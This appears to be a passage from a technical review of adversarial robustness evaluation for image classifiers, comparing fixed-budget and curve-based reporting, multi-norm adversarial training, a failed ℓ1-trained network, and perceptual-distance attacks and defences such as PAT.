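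Reporting several budgets instead of one does not fully solve the problem either, because however many are tested, the ranking could reverse at the budgets in between. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two separate sets of budgets, there are data and two classifiers for which the first classifier is more robust at every budget in one set and less robust at every budget in the other.

Developers can also optimise a network for a single known budget. Risse and colleagues plotted curves for networks whose training pushes the decision boundary away from the data, up to a chosen ℓ∞ budget. For handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, the slope of the curve changed at about that budget. They suggest that training may have moved the boundary just beyond the budget used for scoring and helped less at larger budgets. Testing only at the training budget would show a good score but miss this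 pattern, which is visible in the curve.

### The case for one stated budget

The best-known ranking at fixed budgets is RobustBench (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a leaderboard that takes its scores from AutoAttack. It has separate tables for the standard ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets and includes only models that a standard attack can test fairly. These models must have mostly nonzero gradients, always give the same answer for the same image, and run no optimisation loop during classification.

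A fixed budget lets a developer make a definite claim about robustness, such as that a model withstands every ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255. Anyone who finds a change within that limit that makes the model misclassify an image has disproved the claim for that image. Croce and colleagues match the leaderboard's distances and budgets to those the developers used in training. They criticise an earlier benchmark for using excessively large perturbations and for testing models against changes that the developers never claimed their models could withstand.

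Large budgets are a problem for curves as well. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, so a model should get no credit for keeping the original label. DOI counts accuracy at every budget up to the largest radius in the pool, even if labels lose their meaning before that point. Risse and colleagues recommend curves but concede that testers still need a way to tell small changes from large ones, especially when two curves cross.

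A poor choice of that limit would undermine a fixed-budget ranking. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is unrealistically large, because simple detectors recognise almost all the images that AutoAttack alters within it. This detection rate is a reason to doubt that the budget is a good model of a hidden attack. But standard AutoAttack is not designed to evade detectors, so the result does not show that an attacker who tried to evade them would fail.

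The two ways of reporting also suit different decisions, and a minimum-norm attack provides the results for both. Someone who knows how large a change an attacker can make needs the robust accuracy at that budget, and a higher average over other budgets doesn't make up for low accuracy there. Someone choosing a model without such a limit in mind can learn more from the curve, preferably cut off where the correct label becomes doubtful.

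Scionis and colleagues also recommend using the curve to save computation. A tester who has run the 12,000-query combination on an established model can run the 4,000-query one on a new candidate. More queries can only lower the candidate's curve, so if it already lies below the established model's curve, the tester can reject the candidate early. Rejecting it is safe as long as 12,000 queries is the agreed standard for both models. It does not prove that the candidate is less robust, because a stronger attack might lower the established model's curve as well.

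A leaderboard with a fixed budget can still adopt better attacks. Croce and colleagues invite outside evaluations and say they would replace AutoAttack if another standard attack consistently beat it on many models, without tuning and with similar compute. On the evidence so far, the greedy combinations are a serious candidate under ℓ2, where they were at least as strong as AutoAttack on 29 of the 30 models. Under ℓ∞ they were at least as strong on only 13, even with 12,000 queries, so AutoAttack remains the better choice for the ℓ∞ leaderboard.

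## Training on one distance and testing on another

C6 ranks first under ℓ∞ but fourteenth under ℓ1. The ranked models differ in architecture, data and training method as well as in the distance used in training, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of that distance. A fairer comparison would use models of one architecture, trained identically except for the distance.

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) makes this comparison on CIFAR-10, with budgets of 4/255 for ℓ∞ and 2000/255 (about 7.8) for ℓ1. In the union column, an image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under both the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks.

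| Trained against | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both, average loss | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Both, worst perturbation | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

Robustness carried over much better from ℓ1 to ℓ∞ than from ℓ∞ to ℓ1. The ℓ1-trained network kept 53.4% under ℓ∞, while the ℓ∞-trained network kept 16.4% under ℓ1.

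Robustness can also appear to transfer better than it does. On MNIST, a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks kept 78.1% accuracy under PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 2, while a network trained against ℓ2 attacks kept 74.7%. An attack that follows the decision boundary without using gradients reduced the ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy to 14.0%.

Tramèr and Boneh traced the discrepancy to the network's first layer, which had learned to filter out pixel values below about 0.3, the ℓ∞ budget. Most MNIST pixels are 0, so an ℓ∞ attack can't push them past the threshold. An ℓ2 attack can, but the gradient below the threshold is almost zero, so PGD can't use it to find which pixels to raise.

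### Why resisting one distance can rule out another

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that for some data, no classifier can resist both distances. Their data have one strong feature and many weak ones:

> y is +1 or −1, with equal probability
>
> x₀ equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise
>
> x₁, …, x_d are independent and normally distributed, with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d

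When d = 10,000, α = 2 and p = 0.95, η is 0.02. A classifier that uses only the sign of x₀ is right 95% of the time. One that adds up the weak features is right 97.7% of the time, because the sum for a positive example has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 100.

An ℓ∞ change of 2η = 0.04 moves x₀ by at most 0.04 but can shift the sum by 400, which reduces the second classifier's accuracy to 2.3%. An ℓ1 change of 2 can reverse the sign of x₀ and reduce the first classifier's accuracy to zero, but it moves the sum by at most 2. Like A and B from the first section, one classifier relies on a single entry and the other on all of them.

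According to the theorem, no classifier can average more than 50% accuracy against the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks. An attacker can use the ℓ∞ budget to subtract 0.04 from every weak feature of a positive example, so that the strong feature looks positive and the weak ones look negative. Using the ℓ1 budget to reverse the strong feature of a negative example produces exactly the same distribution. No classifier can tell the two cases apart, so its accuracies on them always add up to 100%. The average is therefore 50%, no better than answering +1 every time, and worst-case attacks can only lower it.

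Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar bound for ℓ∞ changes combined with small rotations and shifts of an image.

The theorem uses perturbation budgets large enough to reverse all the evidence that a feature carries about the label, but people can still recognise photographs perturbed within the usual budgets. The theorem therefore shows that a severe conflict is possible, but the size of the conflict on real images has to be measured.

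On CIFAR-10 the conflict was mild. The best networks for each single distance had accuracies of 71.0% and 66.2%, so without any trade-off one network could reach a union accuracy of 66.2%. The best network trained on both distances reached 61.1%, about five points lower.

The network misclassified mostly the same images under both attacks. If its failures under ℓ∞ and ℓ1 had been independent, its union accuracy would have been about 41%. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that some images are easier to classify robustly, whatever the distance.

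### Three ways to train on several distances

The last two rows of the table come from the two simplest methods. Both run a separate attack for each distance on every training image. The averaging method, AVG, trains on all the resulting perturbations, while the worst-case method, MAX, trains only on the one with the highest loss. With three distances, either method needs about three times as much attack computation as ordinary adversarial training.

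Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, combine the distances inside a single attack instead. Their method, multi steepest descent or MSD, relies on the fact that the best small step depends on how one measures its size. For a loss gradient of (3, −4, 0, 0) and a step size α, the steepest steps are:

> ℓ∞: α · (1, −1, 0, 0)
>
> ℓ2: α · (0.6, −0.8, 0, 0)
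>
> ℓ1: α · (0, −1, 0, 0)

The attack starts from a perturbation δ of zero and repeats the following steps, 50 times for CIFAR-10:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ.
2. For each distance, take its steepest step from δ and project the result onto the region that its budget permits. This gives three candidates.
3. Compute the loss at each candidate and keep the one with the highest loss as the new δ.

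The weight optimiser then trains the network on x + δ. Each step of the search starts from the perturbation selected at the previous step, so the search can move between permitted regions, whereas a separate PGD run stays within one.

Maini and colleagues trained six CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture and tested them with perturbation budgets of 0.03 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1.

| Training | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
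|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| ℓ2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| ℓ1 only | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| MAX | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| AVG | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

MSD had the highest union accuracy, 12 points above MAX, and its ℓ∞ accuracy was less than three points below that of the network trained on ℓ∞ alone. The lead over MAX is odd in theory, because MAX would already train on the worst perturbation in the union if each separate search found the true maximum. The lead must therefore come from imperfect searches or from the way training unfolds.

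MSD was also easier to tune. In a search over settings on MNIST, about 40% of the MSD runs exceeded 50% union accuracy, while only 10% of the MAX runs exceeded 40% accuracy. Maini and colleagues had to reduce the ℓ2 training budget from 0.5 to 0.3 to get reasonable CIFAR-10 results from MAX and AVG.

Maini and colleagues also compared MSD with Tramèr and Boneh's networks, at the smaller budgets and on a larger architecture. MSD led by only 63.2% to 61.1%, and even this lead is doubtful. They ran their attacks without restarts, believing that this matched the earlier tests, but Tramèr and Boneh report 20 restarts for their gradient attacks on CIFAR-10.

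Croce and Hein (2021) later measured lower scores with the ℓ1 version of AutoAttack they built in *Mind the Box*. At the ℓ1 budget of 12, accuracy was 46.8% for AVG, compared with the published 54.0%, and 46.5% for MSD, compared with 53.0%. Union accuracy can't exceed accuracy under any one distance, so the 47.0% union accuracy published for MSD was too high by at least 0.5 percentage points.

### Fewer distances in the training loop

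Training on all three distances may be unnecessary. Suppose a linear classifier with weights w and score s resists every ℓ1 change of size 12 and every ℓ∞ change of size 0.03. By the dual-norm rule, s is greater than 12 times the largest absolute weight and greater than 0.03 times the sum of the absolute weights. Multiplying the two inequalities gives

> s² > 0.36 · max|wᵢ| · Σ|wᵢ| ≥ 0.36 · Σwᵢ²

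so s is greater than 0.6 times the Euclidean length of w. The classifier therefore resists every ℓ2 change up to 0.6, which covers the usual budget of 0.5 without any ℓ2 training.

This guarantee does not extend to deep networks, but Croce and Hein used the same geometry in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning of Robust Classifiers* (2022). They start with a network that is already robust to attacks under one distance and train it further against only ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks. Three passes through the CIFAR-10 training set were enough, and their best network exceeded 51% union accuracy.

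*RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) penalises differences between the network's outputs under two attacks. It reached 53.3% by fine-tuning, and 44.6% under AutoAttack with a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. The second figure is lower than the one Maini and colleagues published for a network of about the same size, probably because AutoAttack is stronger than the attacks they used.

Training on several distances does not guarantee a balanced result, as C9's low rank under ℓ∞ showed.

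A network with good union accuracy may still fail when an attacker mixes two kinds of change, using part of each budget. For a linear classifier, mixing ℓ1 and ℓ∞ changes gives no advantage, because a weighted average of two effects can't exceed the larger one. Tramèr and Boneh found that it lowered accuracy slightly on their CIFAR-10 network, from 61.1% to 58.0%. Mixing ℓ∞ changes with rotations and shifts lowered accuracy more, from 65.7% to 56.0%, on a network trained against both.

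### The ℓ1-trained network that resisted nothing

The strangest result in Maini and colleagues' table is that the network trained only on ℓ1 attacks failed against ℓ1 attacks. Liang and colleagues later tested an ℓ1-trained network from the same release. It classified 73.29% of unaltered images correctly, but at an ℓ1 budget of 12 its accuracy fell to 0.97% under APGD with cross-entropy loss, 0.00% under APGD with margin loss and 2.28% under Square Attack.

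Maini and colleagues had reported the problem themselves. The network kept 69.1% accuracy under their ℓ1 version of PGD but 8.4% under the pointwise attack, which doesn't use gradients. Training had made the network robust to the attack it was trained on, but not to ℓ1 perturbations in general.

ℓ1 training can work, however. A network that Jiang, Liu and colleagues trained against ℓ1 attacks for *Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against ℓ1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (2023) kept about 52% at the same budget in Scionis and colleagues' 2026 tests.

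One possible cause is a flaw that Croce and Hein found in earlier ℓ1 attacks, including those of Maini and colleagues and of Tramèr and Boneh. These attacks projected the perturbation onto the ℓ1 budget, then clipped the pixels to the range from 0 to 1. The resulting image is permitted but usually isn't the nearest permitted one, and it leaves part of the budget unused.

Take an image with two pixels, (0.9, 0.2), and an ℓ1 budget of 0.6. Suppose a step has produced a total change of (0.8, 0.6). The ℓ1 projection subtracts the same amount from each entry until the sizes add up to the budget, which gives (0.4, 0.2). But the first pixel can rise by only 0.1 before it reaches 1, so clipping leaves (0.1, 0.2), which uses half the budget. The exact projection takes the pixel limits into account from the start:

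> size of changeᵢ = max(0, min(|δᵢ| − λ, room for pixel i to move))

It chooses a nonnegative λ so that the sizes add up to the budget, or sets λ to zero if they already fit. Here λ is 0.1 and the result is (0.1, 0.5), which uses the whole budget. Croce and Hein showed that computing λ takes about as long as the ordinary ℓ1 projection.

The fault matters most when a step changes few pixels by large amounts. In Croce and Hein's simulations, when a step changed fewer than 50 entries, the faulty projection put the result far inside the permitted region, while the exact projection put it on the boundary. SLIDE, the standard ℓ1 attack by Tramèr and Boneh, changes 31 entries of a CIFAR-10 image per step, and Maini and colleagues' attack changes 5 to 20.

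### How much the projection explains

Correcting the projection does not explain the score of zero. An inexact projection weakens an attack, so it could only have made the network look more robust than it was. Every perturbation that caused a misclassification was within the budget, and the pointwise attack had revealed the weakness before the correction.

The fault could still have spoiled the training by leaving part of the permitted region out of it, but other networks trained with the same faulty projection did not collapse. Maini and colleagues' AVG and MSD networks kept about 46.5% accuracy under the corrected ℓ1 attacks, though they were also trained on the other two distances. Tramèr and Boneh's network was trained only on ℓ1 and kept 66.2%, at the smaller budget of 7.8. No result from ℓ1 APGD confirms that figure, but the network also kept 84.7% under the pointwise attack, so it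 passed the check that Maini and colleagues' ℓ1-trained network failed.

The number of entries changed per step looks more important. Tramèr and Boneh noticed that training with a fixed number made the network overfit to the attack, so they drew the number at random for each attack, between 0.5% and 20% of the entries (roughly 15 to 614 on CIFAR-10). Maini and colleagues also drew it at random, but only from 5 to 20 entries.

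Croce and Hein trained a network with SLIDE at its usual 31 entries, using ten steps per attack. After about 4,000 training iterations, the network's accuracy under a 100-step ℓ1 APGD attack fell to nearly zero, while its accuracy under SLIDE stayed high. Raising the number of entries to about 154 prevented this collapse, although the final robust accuracy was only around 50%.

They then trained with ten steps of their ℓ1 APGD, which starts with dense steps and gradually makes them sparser. The resulting network had 60.3% accuracy under the ℓ1 AutoAttack and 59.7% under a combination of five other attacks. Jiang and colleagues also attribute the instability of ℓ1 training to steps that change only a few coordinates, and their method avoids such steps.

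This evidence doesn't fully rule out the projection as a cause of the collapse, because moving from 31 entries to 154 made the steps denser and also reduced the projection's error. ℓ1 APGD changed the step size as well. A clean test would repeat the failed SLIDE training with 31 entries and the exact projection. If the network still collapsed, the sparse steps would be the cause. The exact projection made SLIDE only slightly stronger in attacks on trained networks, so the projection alone probably doesn't explain the gap between 0% and 52%.

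### Unseen patterns or unseen regions

Liang and colleagues suggest that transfer is poor because an adversarially trained network may resist only the solution patterns it has seen in training. Croce and Hein's hypothesis about the ℓ1 collapse is a special case of this explanation. They suspect that the standard attack produces perturbations of nearly constant sparsity and does not explore the rest of the permitted region.

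A simpler explanation, which doesn't involve patterns, is that different distances permit different changes and training covers only the permitted ones. An ℓ1 budget of 12 allows an attacker to change 12 entries from 0 to 1, while an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 allows no entry to change by more than 0.03. Conversely, changing all 3,072 entries by 0.03 gives an ℓ1 size of about 92, far over the ℓ1 budget. An ℓ∞-trained network would be expected to fail under ℓ1 attacks on either explanation, so the transfer tables don't show which is correct.

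The two accounts differ on perturbations that lie inside the training region but have an unfamiliar pattern. The evidence on these perturbations is mostly against the pattern account, at least for ℓ∞ training. Adding PWCF's more varied perturbations to APGD's lowered the robust accuracy of an ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network by only 0.07 points. If such networks resisted only familiar patterns, the extra variety should have caused many more misclassifications.

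An experiment by Maini and colleagues weakly supports the same conclusion. When they removed ℓ2 from MSD training on MNIST, accuracy under ℓ2 PGD fell by only 2%. This is roughly what we would expect from the linear argument, since resisting ℓ1 changes of 10 and ℓ∞ changes of 0.3 guarantees resistance to ℓ2 changes of up to 1.73, close to the tested budget of 2. But they report this result only for PGD, and gradient attacks have badly overestimated ℓ2 robustness on MNIST before.

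The region account also does not easily explain why Tramèr and Boneh's ℓ1-trained network kept 53.4% accuracy under ℓ∞ attack. Changing every entry by 4/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ1 size of about 48, which is six times the training budget, and the pattern is much denser than typical ℓ1 perturbations. Neither account in its simplest form predicts that much transfer, so training evidently changes how the network responds beyond the region and patterns it covers.

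The ℓ1 collapse is the strongest evidence that unseen perturbation patterns cause failures, because training and testing used the same distance and budget. But gradient masking could also explain it. The pointwise attack also makes sparse changes, yet it broke Maini and colleagues' network, so unfamiliar sparsity doesn't explain that failure well, although sparse perturbations can differ in other ways.

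Two experiments would separate these explanations. The first needs only existing networks and limits the attacker to both an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 and an ℓ1 budget of 12, which allows up to 400 entries to change by the full 0.03. Such changes lie inside the region covered by ℓ∞ training but are much sparser than usual ℓ∞ perturbations, with a sparsity ratio of 20 instead of 55. The tester would count the images that the network classifies correctly under a strong ℓ∞ attack but misclassifies under this restricted one. A large number would support the pattern account, and a number near zero would suggest that ℓ1 attacks succeed by leaving the ℓ∞ region.

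In the second experiment, the tester would train several networks under ℓ1, using the exact projection and a different step sparsity for each. The tester would then attack every network with perturbations of every sparsity, including some made on other networks. If a network resists all perturbations of its training sparsity, including those made on other networks, but fails on the rest, it has learned a pattern. If it also fails on perturbations of its training sparsity that were made on other networks, it has only learned to mislead its training attack.

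## Perceptual distance as a perturbation model

An ℓp budget limits how much pixel values can change, but the size of that change is a poor guide to how different an image looks. For example, if an image consists of alternating black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, shifting it sideways by one pixel inverts every pixel. This is the largest possible change under any ℓp distance, yet the two images look the same.

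Conversely, changes of exactly equal ℓ∞ size can differ in whether they preserve an image's correct label. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) illustrates this with several changes to a photograph of a rose hip. An ℓ∞ budget large enough for the label-preserving changes also admits the label-changing ones, and a smaller budget excludes both.

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) aimed for a single perturbation model that covers every change people cannot see. No formula gives the difference a person perceives, so they approximated it with a neural network.

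### A distance between internal features

Their measure is a version of LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2018. It compares what happens inside an image network when it processes the two images. At each position in the image, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers, one per channel. LPIPS scales every list to length 1, divides by the square root of the number of positions in the layer, and joins the results from all L layers into one long vector φ. The perceptual distance is the ℓ2 distance between two such vectors:

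> φ(x) = ( ĝ₁(x)/√(w₁h₁), …, ĝ_L(x)/√(w_L·h_L) )
>
> d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

Here ĝ is a layer's scaled output, and w and h are the layer's width and height. Suppose a network has one layer with four positions and two channels, and a perturbation changes the output at one position from (3, 4) to (4, 3). After scaling, these become (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which are 0.28 apart. Dividing by √4 gives a perceptual distance of 0.14. A change from (3, 4) to (6, 8) would give a distance of zero, because both scale to (0.6, 0.8).

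The network that measures the distance can be the classifier itself or a separate one. For testing, Laidlaw and colleagues used a separate AlexNet because its distances agreed best with human judgements. They had shown people 2,800 pairs of images for one second each and asked whether the two images were the same. Most pairs were an original and its perturbed version. Across attacks, the average AlexNet distance had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different. Because this correlation uses averages for whole attacks, the distance may be much less accurate for a single image.

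### Attacks within a perceptual budget

PGD needs a good step direction and a projection, and the perceptual distance has no simple formula for either. Laidlaw and colleagues' first attack, Perceptual PGD or PPGD, approximates both. It treats the loss and the features as linear near the current image and looks for the step that raises the loss most for a given change in the features:

> step ∝ (JᵀJ)⁻¹ ∇L

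The matrix J records how strongly each pixel affects each feature. Suppose two pixels have the same loss gradient and affect separate features, but the second pixel's effect is ten times as strong. PPGD then changes the first pixel 100 times as much as the second. The attack therefore favours changes that have little effect on the measuring network's features.

The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack, or LPA, replaces the budget with a penalty on any excess:

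> maximise L(f(x′), y) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

If λ is too small, the search leaves the budget, and if it is too large, the search makes little progress on the loss. LPA therefore tries several values of λ and projects the final image back into the budget. A faster version, Fast-LPA, skips the search over λ and the final projection, so its images can exceed the budget. Laidlaw and colleagues consider Fast-LPA unusable for evaluation but good enough for training.

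### Results on attacks not used in training

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) uses Fast-LPA as its inner search. Laidlaw and colleagues trained one version with AlexNet distances and another with distances from the network being trained, so that the distance changed along with the weights. They tested both against five attacks that they hadn't used in training: ℓ∞, ℓ2, changes to the JPEG-compressed form of the image, small spatial distortions, and recolouring. The table gives accuracies on ImageNet-100. The union column gives the share of images classified correctly under all five attacks, and LPA is a separate test.

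| Training | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | JPEG | Spatial | Recolouring | Union | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| ℓ2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| PAT, own features | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% | 2.4% |
| PAT, AlexNet | 75.7% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 55.9% | 39.0% | 40.8% | 25.5% | 1.6% |

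Both versions had more than twice the union accuracy of the ℓ2-trained network. The AlexNet version was about as accurate as that network against ℓ∞, ℓ2 and JPEG attacks, so its advantage came from higher accuracy against spatial distortions and recolouring.

PAT compares less favourably with training on several attacks at once. Laidlaw and colleagues judged the stronger methods of this kind too computationally demanding for ImageNet-100 and ran them only on CIFAR-10. Training on the worst of several attacks reached a union accuracy of 21.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 21.9% and 27.8% for the two versions of PAT. The version that reached 27.8% classified only 71.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 84.0% for training on the worst attack. However, PAT used none of the test attacks during training and took a quarter of the time to train.

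### One network, four solvers

Liang and colleagues retested the AlexNet version of PAT on the whole ImageNet-100 validation set with a perceptual budget of 0.5. They compared Laidlaw and colleagues' three attacks with their own solver, PWCF, which needs no projection, so it can handle this distance directly. They counted an attack as successful only if it produced a misclassified image within the budget.

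| Solver | Success, margin | Success, cross-entropy | Over budget, margin | Over budget, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPGD | 38.5% | 25.5% | 0.00% | 5.44% |
| Fast-LPA | 56.8% | 3.54% | 41.6% | 73.8% |
| LPA | 97.0% | 80.5% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| PWCF | 100% | 93.6% | 0.00% | 0.62% |

With margin loss, robust accuracy was 61.5% under PPGD and zero under PWCF. The distance, budget and network were the same, so zero is the correct figure, and any higher figure means the attack failed to find adversarial examples that exist within the budget.

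Some of the cross-entropy results are worse than no attack. The network misclassifies about 25% of the unaltered images, and these must count as successes, since PWCF could not otherwise have reached 100%. An attack that returned every image unchanged would therefore have scored about 25%. PPGD with cross-entropy barely beat that, and Fast-LPA scored 3.54%. A tester should recognise the Fast-LPA figure as an error, because it would imply a robust accuracy of 96%, and no network can be more accurate under attack than without one.

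With margin loss, Fast-LPA and PPGD failed for different reasons. Most of Fast-LPA's failures were images that exceeded the budget; 58.4% of its images stayed within it, and nearly all of those fooled the network. PPGD never exceeded the budget, so its failures were all images for which it found no change that fooled the network.

Counting the over-budget images as successes would have been the opposite mistake, because they do not disprove a claim about smaller changes. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes such a case. Published attacks reduced the accuracy of a defence that combines predictions from many layers of one network to nearly zero, but they used perturbations well over the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. In a preliminary test within that budget, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was more than 20%. But the test used a stronger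 version of the defence, so the budget may explain only part of the difference.

Laidlaw and colleagues' own LPA had already reduced the PAT network's accuracy to 1.6%, so the result for PAT was not new. Their PPGD had also been stronger than in the re-test, leaving 31.1% accuracy instead of 61.5%. The settings probably differed, so the re-test may understate what PPGD can do. Fast-LPA's low scores confirm its developers' warning against using it for evaluation.

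### Whether the budget is too large

Liang and colleagues also used PWCF to estimate the perceptual radius of 85 images. Every radius was far below 0.5, so they concluded that 0.5 is too large to be a reasonable budget.

A budget is too large if it permits changes that people notice or that alter the correct label. The small radii don't show that 0.5 is too large, because they measure the network's weakness rather than the visibility of the changes. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network has 0% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, so its radii are all within that budget too, but this is no argument against using 8/255. The small radii do show that 0.5 is a poor budget for ranking networks. Under LPA, all four networks in the ImageNet-100 table scored between 0% and 2.4%, so the scores barely distinguish them.

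A more serious problem is that neural networks compute perceptual distances, and these networks have adversarial examples too. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) tested DreamSim, a newer learned measure of image similarity. Small ℓ∞ or ℓ2 changes reduced the accuracy of single DreamSim models to nearly zero, while measures built on adversarially trained networks kept some accuracy.

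A perceptual attack can therefore succeed by exploiting AlexNet as well as the classifier, finding an image that looks different to people but has a small measured distance. Laidlaw and colleagues' human study checked for this in images from PPGD and LPA, but not in images from PWCF, which searches harder and so has more opportunity to exploit the distance. Human ratings of PWCF's images would show whether its small radii correspond to changes people cannot see.

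Researchers have since become more cautious about such measures. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine measures of image quality because they can disagree on adversarial images. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) treats a lower LPIPS distance only as evidence of less measured distortion, not as evidence that people would not notice the change.

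*SCOOTER* (2025) instead used human ratings to evaluate six attacks that alter colours or use diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. The attacks targeted a ResNet-50 trained to resist ℓp changes. How noticeable an altered image was had almost no correlation with how well it fooled other models, so an attack's success rate can't replace human ratings of how noticeable its changes are.

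### Whether perceptual training generalises

Laidlaw and colleagues present PAT as a defence that generalises to unseen attacks. Liang and colleagues dispute this with three arguments.

They first attacked the ℓ2-trained network and the AlexNet version of PAT with APGD at an ℓ1 budget of 1,200, and accuracy fell to 0% on both. On the PAT network, the median ℓ1 radius they measured was 390.6, less than a third of that budget. Measured radii are upper bounds on the smallest adversarial perturbation, so half the images in that sample were certain to fail at 390.6, and it is unsurprising that nearly all would fail at 1,200.

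The PAT network kept about 40% accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 4.7, which was only two thirds of its median ℓ2 radius. The same fraction of the median ℓ1 radius would be about 270. A test on which both networks score zero can't show which is more robust. Testing them at an ℓ1 budget of about 270, or comparing their ℓ1 radii, could show whether PAT helps against ℓ1 attacks.

Their second argument is that perceptual perturbations have sparsity ratios similar to those of ℓ2 perturbations, which may explain why the two networks have comparable robustness. But the networks are comparably robust to only three of the five attacks. Against spatial distortions, the AlexNet version of PAT had 39.0% accuracy and the ℓ2-trained network 22.8%, and PAT's union accuracy was twice that of the ℓ2-trained network. Perturbations with similar sparsity ratios can still change different pixels, so training on them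 can have different effects.

Finally, Liang and colleagues showed that the perturbation patterns change if the features are compared with an ℓ1 distance instead of ℓ2, or if PWCF replaces LPA. They expect PAT to be as vulnerable to unfamiliar patterns as ℓp training, but they tested this prediction about training only by looking at perturbations. They conclude that it remains unclear whether perceptual distances help robustness to generalise, which is a milder verdict than their arguments suggest.

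Better evidence comes from attacks that neither team designed. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of attacks that developers must not use in training. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark around eight main attacks in a later version of the paper. Some imitate snow, wood grain or a faulty screen, and others warp the image, lower its resolution or cover it with coloured shapes. Each attack uses PGD to optimise the settings of its effect, such as the brightness of each snowflake, instead of the pixels. A model's score is its average accuracy over the eight attacks.

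On a 100-class version of the benchmark, PAT scored 26.2%, compared with 22.6% for the best ℓp-trained network. Adding a penalty on variation in the network's high-level features raised PAT's score to 29.5%. PAT therefore generalises somewhat better than ℓp training, but the gain is much smaller than the doubled union accuracy in the original paper might suggest. The two results are not directly comparable, because a network can raise its benchmark average by resisting some attacks even if it fails against others.

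*MultiRobustBench* (2023) ranks CIFAR-10 networks on nine types of attack at 20 strengths, and its top entries also include a network trained with Fast-LPA. But that network had an advantage because perceptual attacks are one of the nine types.

### Whether rankings agree with ℓp rankings

Model rankings depend on the ℓp distance used, with a different CIFAR-10 model first under each of the four distances. On ImageNet-UA, the ranking by ℓ∞ robustness also differs from the ranking by robustness to unseen attacks. The table shows seven of Kaufmann and colleagues' models, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

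| Model | Adversarial training | No attack | ℓ∞ | Unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-large | none | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |
| ViT-base | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
| ConvNeXt-base | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | none | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| ResNet-50 | ℓ2, 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ResNet-50 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50 | none | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |

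DINOv2, a large model that learned its features from unlabelled images, ranks first on unseen attacks but fifth under ℓ∞. (Another table gives its ℓ∞ accuracy as 27.7%, probably a misprint, since that is its score on unseen attacks.) ConvNeXt-V2-large has no ℓ∞ robustness, yet it beats both adversarially trained ResNets on unseen attacks.

Much of this reordering reflects differences in size, architecture and pretraining. Among the three ResNet-50s, adversarial training raises the unseen-attack score from 1.6% to at least 10%, so ℓp robustness carries over to unseen attacks to some extent. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the two kinds of robustness as correlated but distinct.

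They also recommend ℓ2 training over ℓ∞ training, because the ℓ2-trained ResNet scored 13.9% and the ℓ∞-trained one 10.0%. That lead comes entirely from the JPEG attack, under which the networks scored 39.7% and 6.9%. Averaged over the other seven attacks, they scored 10.2% and 10.4%. On CIFAR-10, ℓ2 training led by 45.8% to 41.5%, but the scores were 51.2% and 51.5% when Kaufmann and colleagues trained on a much larger set of generated images.

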